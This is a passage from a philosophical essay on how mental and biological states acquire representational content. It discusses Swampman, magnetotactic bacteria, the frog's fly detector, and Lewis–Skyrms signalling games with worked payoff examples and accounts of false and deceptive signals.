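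Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that a state's distant history doesn't explain what the state does now, whereas the molecules in water do explain how water behaves. Papineau replied in 2022 that history explains why certain features occur together in many species. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because each evolved to catch insects in flight. Animals' representational systems also evolved separately many times but share features, such as usually being able to recognise one thing from many angles and adjust their responses through learning. Papineau concludes that common selective pressures are the essence of representation.

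This is a good explanation of why representation takes similar forms across the animal kingdom. It doesn't follow that each system needs such a history to represent, and Papineau admits that the history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that one can make the point without a fictitious creature. Ordinary mutations raise a version of the problem, because the first animal with a useful new mechanism has no ancestors that benefited from it. On these accounts, its states may therefore lack the content that identical states have in its descendants.

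Demski treats Swampman as a reason to distinguish two kinds of optimization. A thing is historically optimized if some process optimized it, and structurally optimized if we can predict its features well by assuming it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized, so on that reading they have meaning. The drawback is that some accidents have meaning too. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles probably drift for a moment into the shape "1+1=2". Randomness is the better hypothesis about gas in general, but assuming a purpose predicts the arrangement of that patch at that moment very well.

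On the historical reading, the gas means nothing, but Swampman's first thoughts don't mean anything either. Demski could mostly accept this, because it would take a miracle to produce Swampman. Swampman's thoughts might also lack meaning only briefly. As he looks around, his brain starts correcting its own states to fit what he sees, while the gas disperses. Dretske can give this second reply because he lets learning create functions, but anyone who relies on evolution alone cannot. Demski leaves the choice between the two readings open.

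Structural optimization needs a definition that doesn't mention history. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* discusses one based on compression. Something counts as optimized for a goal if the shortest program that generates a description of it works by searching for whatever best meets that goal. One example is a pile of driftwood whose pieces happen to fit together into a nearly solid sphere. Describing the pieces as "chosen to make a sphere" is much shorter than listing their shapes.

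The definition would probably count Swampman's heart as a pump. It might also count the replica car's gauge as broken, since "a car with a stuck gauge" is a short description of the car. But all three acknowledge that the length of a description depends on what the observer already knows. Observers with different knowledge could therefore assign different functions. Steve also doubts whether compression captures the sense in which a heart is supposed to pump.

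A reply to Demski's post suggests requiring a producer and a consumer instead of a history of selection. Swampman's brain has both and the patch of gas has neither, so this requirement gives the intuitive answer in each case. However, a state may affect many mechanisms in many ways. If content doesn't depend on past selection, the account needs another way to determine which of these effects fixes it.

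### Whether persisting is enough

Many of the systems in the thermodynamic arguments persist but have no ancestors. If persisting were enough to give a system functions, a system that persisted because it tracked its environment might have the function of tracking it. Larry Wright's 1970s analysis of function comes close to allowing this. On his analysis, Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Wright later conceded that this gives the wrong result when a man grips a live electrical pole and the current stops him from letting go. The grip conducts electricity and stays in place because it does, so the analysis wrongly makes conducting electricity its function. By similar reasoning, a boulder's hardness would have the function of resisting the weather.

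Requiring selection among variants excludes both cases, and selection may not need reproduction. Justin Garson argues that it is enough if some items last and others don't because of what they do. For example, a young brain might form many connections and keep the useful ones. The remaining connections would be there because of their effects, even though none of them reproduced. But waves on a beach also grind down soft pebbles and leave hard ones, and the hard pebbles have no function. One could exclude the pebbles by requiring, in addition to persistence, that the items help maintain a larger system that in turn maintains them, as connections do in an animal.

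The magnetic spin in the reversing field doesn't meet even the looser standard. A spin that matched the field less often would last just as long, so its tracking doesn't explain why it still exists. Ueltzhöffer's structures, which draw work from the energy that flows through them, are better candidates. If energy were scarce and its source varied, a structure that tracked the source might survive while others broke up. Tracking the source could then be a function by Garson's standard, but the bound on dissipation doesn't show that any structure has this history. Even if a structure did, its tracking state would have content on a consumer-based account only if some part of the structure responded to it in a way that worked under one condition and failed under another.

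## What exactly a simple organism's state represents

The reason philosophers disagree over cases like the kimu is easier to see in an organism so simple that one can list everything its state might represent. Dretske's 1986 example was a bacterium with an internal compass.

### A compass in a cell

Magnetotactic bacteria grow tiny crystals of magnetite or a similar iron mineral, each in its own membrane. These crystals, called magnetosomes, usually form a chain. The Earth's magnetic field turns the chain, and the whole cell with it, as it would turn a compass needle. Rotating threads called flagella then push the cell along the field line.

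In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north, so a cell that follows it north also moves down. If we treat the Earth as a simple bar magnet, the slope I at magnetic latitude L satisfies tan I = 2 tan L. At 45° the slope is 63°, and a cell that swims 1 millimetre along the field line descends 0.89 millimetres. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes up towards the north, and most of the bacteria there swim south, which also takes them down. Too much oxygen harms these bacteria, and the mud contains less of it than the water above. According to *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria*, the supposed function of following the field is to guide cells down to where oxygen is scarcer.

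Dretske was looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". If somebody holds a bar magnet near a northern bacterium, the cell can follow the magnet's field up into oxygen-rich water and die. Moving the cell to the southern hemisphere has the same effect, because magnetic north points upward there. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* uses the example to show how a familiar cue can mislead an organism when it occurs without the thing it used to accompany.

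It is less clear that the bacterium's state is false. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* reports that Dretske suggested the compass means there is "relatively little oxygen" in a certain direction. If so, the magnet makes the compass wrong. But one could equally say that the compass shows the direction of the magnetic field around it, in which case it remains correct until the cell dies. Dretske concluded that he had not yet found a clear case of error.

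### Five candidate contents

The direction of the chain might represent any of at least five things. Two more cases help tell them apart. In one, an experimenter feeds oxygen into the mud from below, and in the other, somebody poisons the mud.

| The chain points towards | Bar magnet aims the cell upwards | Northern cell moved south | Oxygen enters from below | Mud is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
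| Where the local field points | True | True | True | True |
| Magnetic north | False | True | True | True |
| Down | False | False | True | True |
| Less oxygen | False | False | False | True |
| Safety | False | False | False | False |

On the simple causal theory, the chain represents the local field, because the local field turns it. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence implies the same. The Earth's field acts on the cell only through the local field, so it couldn't turn the chain if local fields didn't. But a local field, such as a bar magnet's, would still turn the chain if the Earth had no field.

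Neander's account probably selects magnetic north. It requires that selection favoured the system for responding to the thing it represents. Oxygen doesn't turn the chain, so selection can't have favoured the chain for responding to oxygen. The Earth's field does turn it, and responding to the field at one spot is a means of responding to the Earth's field. (Neander designed the account for perceptual systems, and a bacterium may not have one.)

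Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the compass and asks what had to be true for them to do their job. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan argues that it makes no difference to these mechanisms whether the magnet points to magnetic north or the North Star, so long as it points towards less oxygen. But earlier cells reached less oxygen by swimming down, so both "down" and "less oxygen" help explain why the compass was useful, and Millikan would need a further rule to choose between them. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* counts a signal as true when the response to it helps the responder survive. Taken strictly, this means that the compass represents safety.

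Dretske's own account doesn't determine which of these things the bacterium's state represents. Where there are no bar magnets, the chain indicates several of them at once, and it indicates less oxygen by indicating north. Dretske therefore added the requirement that the organism be able to learn. Suppose a bacterium could also find low oxygen by avoiding light. Its state might still represent a short list of cues, "north or darker", instead of low oxygen itself. But if an animal can go on learning new cues to the same thing, no fixed list will cover them all, and the only remaining candidate is the thing itself. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that animals stop learning when they die, so the list always stops growing eventually. The requirement would also mean that innate perception can't be mistaken, which is hard to accept. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for content in general.

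### The frog's fly

A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly but can also be a pellet. Fodor imagined a pond in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Whatever made snapping at flies useful there made snapping at small, dark, moving things equally useful. We can say either that the frog has a fly detector, which responds wrongly to a pellet, or that it has a detector of small, dark, moving things, which responds correctly. If the detector's function depends on which description we choose, so does its content, and a theory that derives content from function has not explained content by natural facts alone.

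The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why a heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound. This works when only one of the two properties helped, but in the frog's case both did, because earlier frogs got their food by detecting specks.

Neander compares this with a gene in an antelope. The gene changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which raises its oxygen uptake. The antelope can then climb to richer pasture, which improves its health. Selection favoured the gene for this whole sequence of effects. Likewise, selection favoured the frog's detector for responding to specks, for helping the frog catch them and for feeding the frog. The difficulty doesn't depend on the perfect overlap in Fodor's pond, since it would remain even if half the specks were inedible.

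Fodor later turned to properties that cannot occur without each other, such as having three straight sides and having three angles. A defender can reply that two properties with all the same effects are one property. The thought that a figure has three sides would then differ from the thought that it has three angles in the concepts it contains.

### Distance and specificity

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two problems that these examples mix together. A fly reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern makes neurons fire. The distance problem is to explain why the neurons represent the fly and not the light or the pattern. The specificity problem is to explain whether they represent the fly as a fly, a small dark thing, a meal or something free of poison, since all of these properties may have mattered to the frog's ancestors.

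The bacterium shows that what a state represents may not be one of its causes. The Earth's magnetic field produces the local field, which turns the bacterium's compass. Oxygen plays no part in turning the compass, but tends to be scarce in the direction the compass points. A theory that considers only a state's causes, however distant, therefore can't identify low oxygen as what the state represents.

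Millikan's theory seems to handle the distance problem easily, since frogs feed on flies rather than patterns of light. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a frog can't catch a fly without light from it, so light was also among the conditions for success. Artiga answers that we should suppose the state has already occurred, and then ask what else the frog needed. It needed a fly within reach. The light isn't a further condition, because its role was to produce the state. This answer is convincing, and Neander's distinction between means and ends excludes the light in another way, so the distance problem looks solvable.

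It is harder to say how specific the content is. A frog benefited from snapping at a fly only if the fly was uninfected and, as the philosopher Hall noted, no crow was nearby. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that the frog represents something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Nicholas Agar combined the properties that mattered and proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. That removes the indeterminacy, but Artiga objects that nobody studying such animals attributes contents that combine every useful property. Neander pointed out that a theory can assign determinate contents and still be wrong, as a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday would be.

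Artiga proposes starting with Millikan's list of properties that mattered and choosing the one that best explains why the others occur together. Dragonflies have neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the right part of their view. Suppose they hunted only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is winged or nutritious. On this proposal, the neurons therefore represent a mosquito. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests. They need something that is liquid and evaporates, and being water explains both properties, so their states represent water.

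This works well for water, where one underlying nature explains everything that matters, but less well for real dragonflies, which also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid doesn't explain the presence of mosquitoes, so the content of the dragonfly's state becomes "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. Artiga accepts this and suggests "bug" as an approximate translation. But the list gets longer with every edible species, even if the dragonfly treats them all alike.

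The result also depends on which properties are on the list. If the bacterium's list contains "down", "less oxygen" and "safety", the rule probably selects "down", because being deeper in the mud explains why a place has less oxygen, which explains why it is safer. Someone who leaves "down" off the list, reasoning that only oxygen affects the cell's health, will get "less oxygen" instead.

### What the content has to explain

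One could instead choose the content that best explains what the animal does. Suppose a frog snaps at 100 moving specks, 80 of them flies and 20 pellets, and ignores 30 flies that are sitting still. "Small, dark and moving" explains when the frog snaps, because it is true of all 100 specks and none of the ignored flies. But it can't explain why 80 snaps fed the frog and 20 didn't. "Food" separates the successful snaps from the failures, but it doesn't explain when the frog snaps, since it is also true of the 30 flies the frog ignored.

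Shea uses the second kind of explanation to support theories based on function. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, he argues that correct representation can explain why behaviour succeeds. His example is a bee's dance, which is correct if there is nectar at the distance and in the direction it represents. By this standard the frog represents food, or something close to it.

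Neander appeals instead to neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. Neuroethologists study how the frog picks out its target, and the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value. According to standard theories of vision, a brain represents an object's visible features before it represents anything hidden, such as whether the object is edible. A theory on which the frog's early visual states represent only food reverses this order.

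On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual error, but a frog's state can still be false. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain that normally helps control snapping, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

Neander's condition may not exclude hidden properties in every case. Suppose the nutrient that frogs needed also turned flies dark. The frog's visual system would then respond to the nutrient by responding to the darkness. The same reasoning that implies the state represents the fly rather than the light would imply that it represents the nutrient. Neander could accept this, but then what a visual state represents would depend on the chemistry of flies, which nobody could discover by studying only the frog's brain.

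The kimu, who seek out red and so avoid their predators, the snorf, raise the same choice. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's view that their state represents the absence of snorf, because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that wanting to watch the sunrise is reason enough to climb a hill. Price's reading also makes it puzzling that a kimu runs towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf. One would have to add that kimu can't correctly represent snorf near anything red, whereas the view that the state represents red explains the behaviour directly.

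The content that an explanation supports therefore depends on what we want to explain. This gives us reason to doubt that the question "What does the frog's state represent?" has only one correct answer, but it isn't a fault in either explanation.

### Leaving the content open

Daniel Dennett thinks such indeterminacy is harmless. Papineau also holds that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. *Situated Neural Representations* argues that basic neural states need not have contents as exact as a sentence's. Researchers can call the frog's state "fly", "food" or "small dark moving entity", as long as the labels apply to the same things where frogs live.

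The labels differ in whether they cover things that frogs don't usually meet, such as pellets, and these are often the cases in which we want to know whether the frog is wrong. If the content is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the state is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. But the damaged frog's state is still false when it lunges at a hand, because a hand is not a fly, frog food or a small dark speck. A state with indeterminate content can therefore be false, though in fewer cases than we might have expected.

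Artiga thinks this concedes too much. If the frog's state has no determinate content, many states in human brains may not have one either, yet cognitive scientists usually assign contents to those states without such reservations. The concern is reasonable, but people can use a belief in many ways, and each further use rules out some candidate contents. Someone who believes that there is a fly on the table may swat it, feed it to a pet frog or photograph it for a book about flies. A pellet would serve none of these purposes, and a dead beetle might serve one. At least in these examples, the frog uses its state only to catch what is in front of it, so far fewer candidates are ruled out.

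### What real bacteria do

Microbiologists have since found that the compass, too, has more than one use. Magnetotactic bacteria also sense oxygen, and the species studied in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis* (Weigel and Pfeiffer, 2026) gathers where oxygen is low, at 2 to 4 micromoles per litre compared with 216 at the surface. The paper describes earlier experiments in which cells without oxygen swam towards one magnetic pole, then reversed towards the other as soon as air reached them.

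A northern cell swims north when it has too much oxygen and south when it has too little, which narrows what its chain could represent. If the chain's north end represented safety, it would be wrong whenever the cell had too little oxygen, even though the cell still uses it successfully then. "Less oxygen this way" and "down this way" both fit the two uses, because the cell can swim in that direction or the opposite one, depending on what it needs.

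Weigel and Pfeiffer found evidence that a misleading magnet can hinder a cell even if the cell also senses oxygen. They grew cultures for about ten generations in upright tubes with more oxygen at the top, under a magnetic field pointing either down or up. Most cells grown under the downward field became north-seeking, and most grown under the upward field became south-seeking. The researchers then put the cells in thin glass tubes and measured how many gathered at the preferred oxygen level. When the field didn't suit a culture's main swimming direction, the peak density was 70% to 75% lower than for a culture that it did suit. Mutants with no magnetosomes, and so no magnet, did better than the mismatched cells.

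*Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment* describes an experiment even closer to Dretske's imagined move across the equator. Northern cells in mud under an upward-pointing field, like that of the southern hemisphere, had almost disappeared after 14 days. Cells whose magnetism the experimenters had reversed stayed at their usual depth.

Fodor's objection concerns properties that always go together, but Weigel and Pfeiffer separated magnetic north from low oxygen by reversing the field. Within about ten generations, most cells swam in whichever direction led from too much oxygen to less. This suggests that selection favors swimming north only because it leads to less oxygen, though nobody yet knows how much of the change comes from selection among cells and how much from individual cells switching direction. The result doesn't show whether selection favors swimming toward less oxygen or swimming down,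 since the two directions coincided in the upright tubes. It also doesn't refute Neander's account, which depends on what turns the chain, because the field turns it in both cultures.

Other findings complicate the textbook account. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes a New England bacterium, nicknamed the barbell, that swims south, and therefore up, when oxygen is high. *Isolation, cultivation and genomic analysis of magnetosome biomineralization genes* notes reports of north-seeking and south-seeking bacteria in both hemispheres. Weigel and Pfeiffer suggest several possible reasons, including reversed oxygen gradients, responses to light, and the production of a few offspring of the opposite type in case conditions change. A compass like the barbell's may well have a different function and therefore, on Millikan's theory, a different content. Dretske's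 argument still holds, because it requires the textbook account to be true of only some bacteria.

The compass also works less well than the usual story suggests. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* reports that the alignment of cells with the field in real sediment can be as low as 1%, which is still enough for them to find their way. A single cell's direction at any one moment is therefore weak evidence of even the local field's direction. By Dretske's standard, which requires certainty, it indicates nothing. Millikan's theory can accommodate this because a slight bias may benefit the cell over many movements, just as beavers benefit from diving at tail slaps that are mostly false alarms.

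The compass's benefit is less certain than the philosophical discussions assume. In Weigel and Pfeiffer's experiments in glass tubes, magnetic cells swimming in a suitable field did about as well as mutants without magnetosomes. Weigel and Pfeiffer suggest that the compass may help more in sediment, where obstacles restrict movement, or in disturbed water. If it turned out never to help, it would have no selected function and, on these theories, no content.

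A simpler reason to doubt that the compass represents anything is that no part of the cell has to detect where the chain points. The field turns the whole cell, and the flagella push it along the line on which it already lies. Oxygen affects which way the cell goes along that line. Millikan's theory requires a mechanism that uses the chain's direction. The flagella do use it in the sense that they would drive the cell elsewhere if the chain pointed elsewhere, but that sense is so broad that a boat's engine would also count as using the direction of a jammed rudder.

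## Signalling games and how signals acquire content

Signalling games model arrangements in which one party acts on what another produces, unlike a magnetotactic bacterium, in which no part has to detect where the compass points. The sender can see the state of the world but can't act on it, while the receiver can act but sees only the sender's signals. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts one of his first examples, the code associated with Paul Revere, in which one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea.

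Lewis wanted to answer W. V. Quine's doubt that conventions could explain how language began. People usually set up a convention by agreeing on it, but they need a language to agree. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, credits Lewis with seeing that a convention needs no agreement if it can become stable through repeated interaction.

### Two states, two signals, two acts

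Suppose the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sender sees which route they take and hangs up one lantern or two. The receiver sees the lanterns and defends either the road or the shore. Both get a payoff of 1 if the defence matches the route and 0 if it doesn't. Each has four possible strategies, which give these average payoffs:

| Sender | One: road, two: shore | One: shore, two: road | Always road | Always shore |
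|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: one, sea: two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Land: two, sea: one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither party can do better by changing strategy alone. Six of the sixteen pairs qualify. Two of them, which Lewis called signalling systems, have a payoff of 1. The other four are pooling equilibria, in which the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always does the same thing. Only the signalling systems are strict, meaning that either party would do worse by changing strategy alone.

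The two signalling systems differ only in which signal goes with which route. The meanings of the lanterns are conventional in the sense that everyone has a reason to follow the system in use, but the other system would have worked just as well.

If the sender uses Revere's code and the receiver uses the opposite one, the payoff is 0, even though the lanterns still carry a full bit of information about the route. Mutual information couldn't determine whether the inverted copy in the first section was right or wrong, but here the receiver's response determines whether a signal is right. One lantern is the right signal for land only if the receiver responds to it by defending the road.

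Lewis thought that people settle on one code because it stands out. For example, someone who finds quicksand might warn others by sinking a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger notes that this works only for people who already take the scarecrow to represent a person. Lewis thought that people then keep to the code because each knows that the others are rational, knows that the others know this, and so on. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked where this shared knowledge comes from and what happens when no code stands out.

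### Codes that nobody intends

Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection and learning. The standard model of selection, the replicator dynamics, assumes large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random. If a strategy makes up a share x of its population, then

rate of change of x = x × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff).

Suppose 60% of senders and 55% of receivers use Revere's code, and the rest use the opposite one. A sender with Revere's code succeeds 55% of the time and a sender with the opposite code succeeds 45% of the time, so Revere's code spreads among senders. It spreads among receivers too, because they succeed with it 60% of the time. As the majority in each population grows, it strengthens the majority in the other. If the majorities conflict at first, the population with the larger majority keeps its code and the other switches.

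*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) also included the pooling strategies. The average payoff never falls, so the populations can't cycle, and every equilibrium except the two signalling systems is unstable. Almost any initial mixture therefore ends in perfect signalling, although nobody intends to communicate anything.

Two individuals can also learn a code. In *Learning to signal* (2009), by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, the sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each draws a ball at random to decide what to do, then returns it to its urn. After a success, each also adds another ball of the same kind.

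Argiento and colleagues proved that the success rate approaches 1 with probability 1, and that each code is equally likely to emerge. The signals would carry no information if both of the sender's urns kept the same mixture of balls, but the proof shows that this situation is unstable. If chance makes one signal slightly more common in the first state, the first act succeeds slightly more often after that signal. These successes add balls that make both the signal and the response more likely, so the difference tends to grow.

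### When signalling stays imperfect

The results are less favourable with three states, three signals and three acts. Suppose senders use signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and a mixture of signals 2 and 3 in state 3. Receivers respond to signals 2 and 3 with act 3, and to signal 1 with a mixture of acts 1 and 2. This arrangement, called partial pooling, succeeds two-thirds of the time. Signals 2 and 3 are synonyms, which leaves only signal 1 for states 1 and 2.

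A mutant sender could use signal 3 for state 2 instead, but most receivers would respond with act 3, the wrong act for that state. A mutant receiver who understood the new code would respond perfectly to such a sender, but rare mutants seldom meet. In simulations of selection with three equally likely states, Huttegger and colleagues found that about 4.7% of starting points led to partial pooling.

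Learning gets stuck more often as the number of states grows. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the urn model for a million plays per run. It failed to approach a signalling system in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Slow learning doesn't explain these failures, because with four states 19% of runs were still failing after 100 million plays. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that success improves on average, whatever the number of states and signals. They also characterised the patterns that can result, including partial pooling.

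Unequal probabilities make the problem worse. Barrett ran the three-state model 100 times for each of these distributions:

| Probabilities of the states | Success from always choosing the likeliest act | Runs that approached a signalling system |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 40% | 69% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 80% | 0% |

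Signalling can fail to evolve even when there are only two states. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a case where one state occurs 90% of the time, so receivers who ignore all signals and assume that state are right 90% of the time. If half the senders always send one signal and half always send the other, a mutant receiver who responds to signals will be right only 50% of the time, and the mutation won't spread. Rare states can still matter if the stakes are high enough, as they are for animals that fail to notice a predator.

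Some changes to the models make signalling more likely to succeed. When Barrett gave the three-state players two extra signals, all 200 runs succeeded. Removing a ball after each failure cut the failure rate in the four-state game to 0.8%, but worsened results in the eight-state game. In the selection model with three states, a mutation rate of 0.1% or 1% was enough for every simulation to reach near-perfect signalling. For two states, Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) calculated that a small mutation rate, equal for senders and receivers, is enough as long as the more likely state has a probability below about 0.78.

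Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but later withdrew this, writing "I was wrong." The models do show that a code can arise without intentions or agreement, which is enough to answer Quine's worry about circularity. How often a code arises depends on the number of states, their probabilities and how the players learn, so we can infer little about any particular animal from the failure rates.

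### Skyrms's measure of content

Skyrms also proposed a measure of what a signal means. The informational content of a signal M is a list, or vector, showing how much the signal changes the probability of each state:

⟨log₂ [P(S₁|M) / P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂|M) / P(S₂)], …⟩.

Each entry is the quantity that Scarantino uses to measure natural information. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a sender produces the signal 90% of the time in the first and 20% of the time in the second. The signal then occurs 55% of the time, and the probability of the first state given the signal is

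0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The probability of the second state is about 0.18. The entries are therefore log₂(0.82/0.5) ≈ 0.71 and log₂(0.18/0.5) ≈ −1.46. Weighting them by the new probabilities gives the amount of information in the signal, 0.82 × 0.71 − 0.18 × 1.46 ≈ 0.32 bits. (If the sender uses a second signal the rest of the time, that signal carries 0.50 bits. The average over both, 0.40 bits, is the mutual information between signals and states.)

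The vector is more specific than mutual information because it shows which state the signal favours. Skyrms treats ordinary propositional content, the kind a sentence can express, as a special case. A signal that reduces the probability of some states to zero means that one of the remaining states obtains. For example, a signal compatible only with states 1 and 2 means "state 1 or state 2".

But a signal can't be false on this account, as Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows:

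1. A signal is false only if the sender produces it in a state that its content rules out.
2. On Skyrms's account, its content rules out a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero.
3. Skyrms treats probabilities as frequencies in the population, so a zero probability means that senders never produce the signal in that state.
4. So senders never produce a signal in a state that its content rules out.

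The signal in the worked case has no propositional content because it doesn't rule out either state. When the second state occurs, the signal raises the probability of the first, which Skyrms calls misinformation. But the signal's content is the same list of probabilities whichever state occurs, and that list is accurate. The content also doesn't depend on the receiver, so it would be the same if the receiver always chose the worst possible act.

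### Content at the nearest perfect code

Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. In the worked case, if receivers mostly respond to the signal as though the first state obtained, then at the nearest such equilibrium, senders send the signal always and only in that state. The signal therefore means that the first state obtains, and it is false 18% of the time.

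Like Stampe's theory, Birch's appeals to what would happen in good conditions. But Birch has a better answer to Fodor's objection, because we can identify a separating equilibrium from the payoffs and strategies without first deciding what any signal means.

Birch tests the proposal on the Philip Sidney game, in which a sender is either needy or healthy and a related donor decides whether to give it water. Suppose water adds 9 units of fitness to a needy sender and 5 to a healthy one, and giving it away takes 4 from the donor. If their relatedness is one half, as it is for parent and offspring, the sender's inclusive fitness also falls by half of the donor's loss. A healthy sender therefore gains 5 − 2 = 3 by getting water. If signalling reduces its fitness by only 2, it has an incentive to signal.

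If half of all senders are needy, there is an equilibrium in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones signal a third of the time, and donors respond to two-thirds of the signals. A quarter of the signals then come from healthy senders. If signalling reduced the sender's payoff by a little over 3, only needy senders would signal. On Birch's account, the signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and healthy senders signal falsely. This matches how biologists describe such cases, but it makes the content of present signals depend on what would happen if signalling reduced the sender's payoff by more than it does now.

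A more serious difficulty, as Birch acknowledges, is that a separating equilibrium depends on how we divide the world into states. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and occasionally give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. That call is false if we count leopards and cheetahs as separate states, but true if we count both as "large cat". Birch has no general rule for choosing between these descriptions, so his proposal can explain how a signal is false only after someone has decided which differences matter.

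### Content from what keeps signalling going

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep informational content and add a second kind, functional content. A signal's functional content depends on which states of the world help to maintain the way senders and receivers use it, much as content in Millikan's theory depends on the conditions under which consumers of a state succeed. A signal has functional content only if selection or learning maintains this use and the receiver responds to it differently than to at least one other signal.

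To calculate it, Shea and colleagues first find a baseline, the average payoff to each party if the receiver always does whatever works best without signals. They then give each state a weight proportional to

P(state | signal) × gain over the baseline in that state.

When the two parties' gains differ, the smaller gain is used. A state counts only if both parties do better than their baselines in it.

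Suppose the sender in the worked case has poor eyesight, which is why it produces the signal 90% of the time in the first state and 20% of the time in the second. The receiver responds to the signal with the act suited to the first state, which earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, compared with a baseline of 0.5. The first state therefore has all the weight. As on Birch's account, the signal means that the first state obtains, so it is false whenever the second state obtains.

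The calculation gives a less natural result when there are too few signals. In one of Shea and colleagues' examples, sender and receiver share these payoffs, and the three states are equally likely:

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4 |

There are only two signals. The best arrangement is to use one for states 1 and 2, to which the receiver responds with act 1, and the other for state 3, to which it responds with act 3. The baseline is 4, from always choosing act 3. Act 1 beats this in state 1 but only equals it in state 2, so the first signal means "state 1". It is therefore false every time the sender uses it in state 2, although both parties are doing as well as they can. (Shea and colleagues say that false content first appears in a later example, but it follows from their definition here.)

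If the payoff for act 1 in state 2 were 4.1 instead of 4, state 2 would get a weight of about 3%. The signal would then mean "state 1 or state 2" and never be false. A small change in the payoff therefore changes the weights only slightly, but it can change whether the signal is ever false. The weights may measure well how far each state supports the signalling, but this example is a reason not to rely on them alone to decide when a signal is in error.

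### Deception and conflicting interests

Functional content is more convincing in cases of deception. In another of Shea and colleagues' examples, males display to females, who then choose whether to mate. A male gets a payoff of 2 if he mates and 1 if he doesn't. Displaying subtracts 0.25 from a high-quality male's payoff and 0.5 from a low-quality male's. A female gets 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one, and 1 for refusing.

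Suppose a third of the males are high-quality. In one equilibrium, high-quality males always display, low-quality males display half the time, and females accept half of the displays. Half of the displaying males are then low-quality, so the display doesn't rule out either kind. But both parties do better than their baselines only when the male is high-quality. The display therefore has the functional content that the male is high-quality, and it is false when a low-quality male produces it. If a female accepts him, he gains at her expense, which Shea and colleagues count as deception. If she refuses, it is only attempted deception.

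Skyrms counts more cases as deception. In one of his examples, a sender uses the same signal in two states. If the receiver could tell the states apart, it would choose an act that gives it a payoff of 10 and the sender 2. Because it can't, it chooses a third act that gives it 8 and the sender 10. Skyrms calls this deception because the signal raises the probability of a state other than the actual one. Shea and colleagues reply that the sender is only withholding information. The signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true, and the receiver does better than its baseline of 6.67.

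This reply seems right. A signal that covers two states always raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one, even when the sender and receiver want the same thing. By Skyrms's standard, partners with too few signals would be deceiving each other. The receiver loses 2 units because the sender is vague, but a person can be harmed by someone's silence without being told anything false.

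A signal can lack functional content when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. Shea and colleagues discuss a game in which the same signal is sent in two states, and the response to it benefits only the sender in the first and only the receiver in the second. Both do better on average than they would without signals, but they never both benefit in the same state. One could treat "state 1 or state 2" as a single state, but Shea and colleagues have no rule that allows this without making every case of pooling count as perfect signalling. Birch's problem of how to divide the world into states therefore arises here too.

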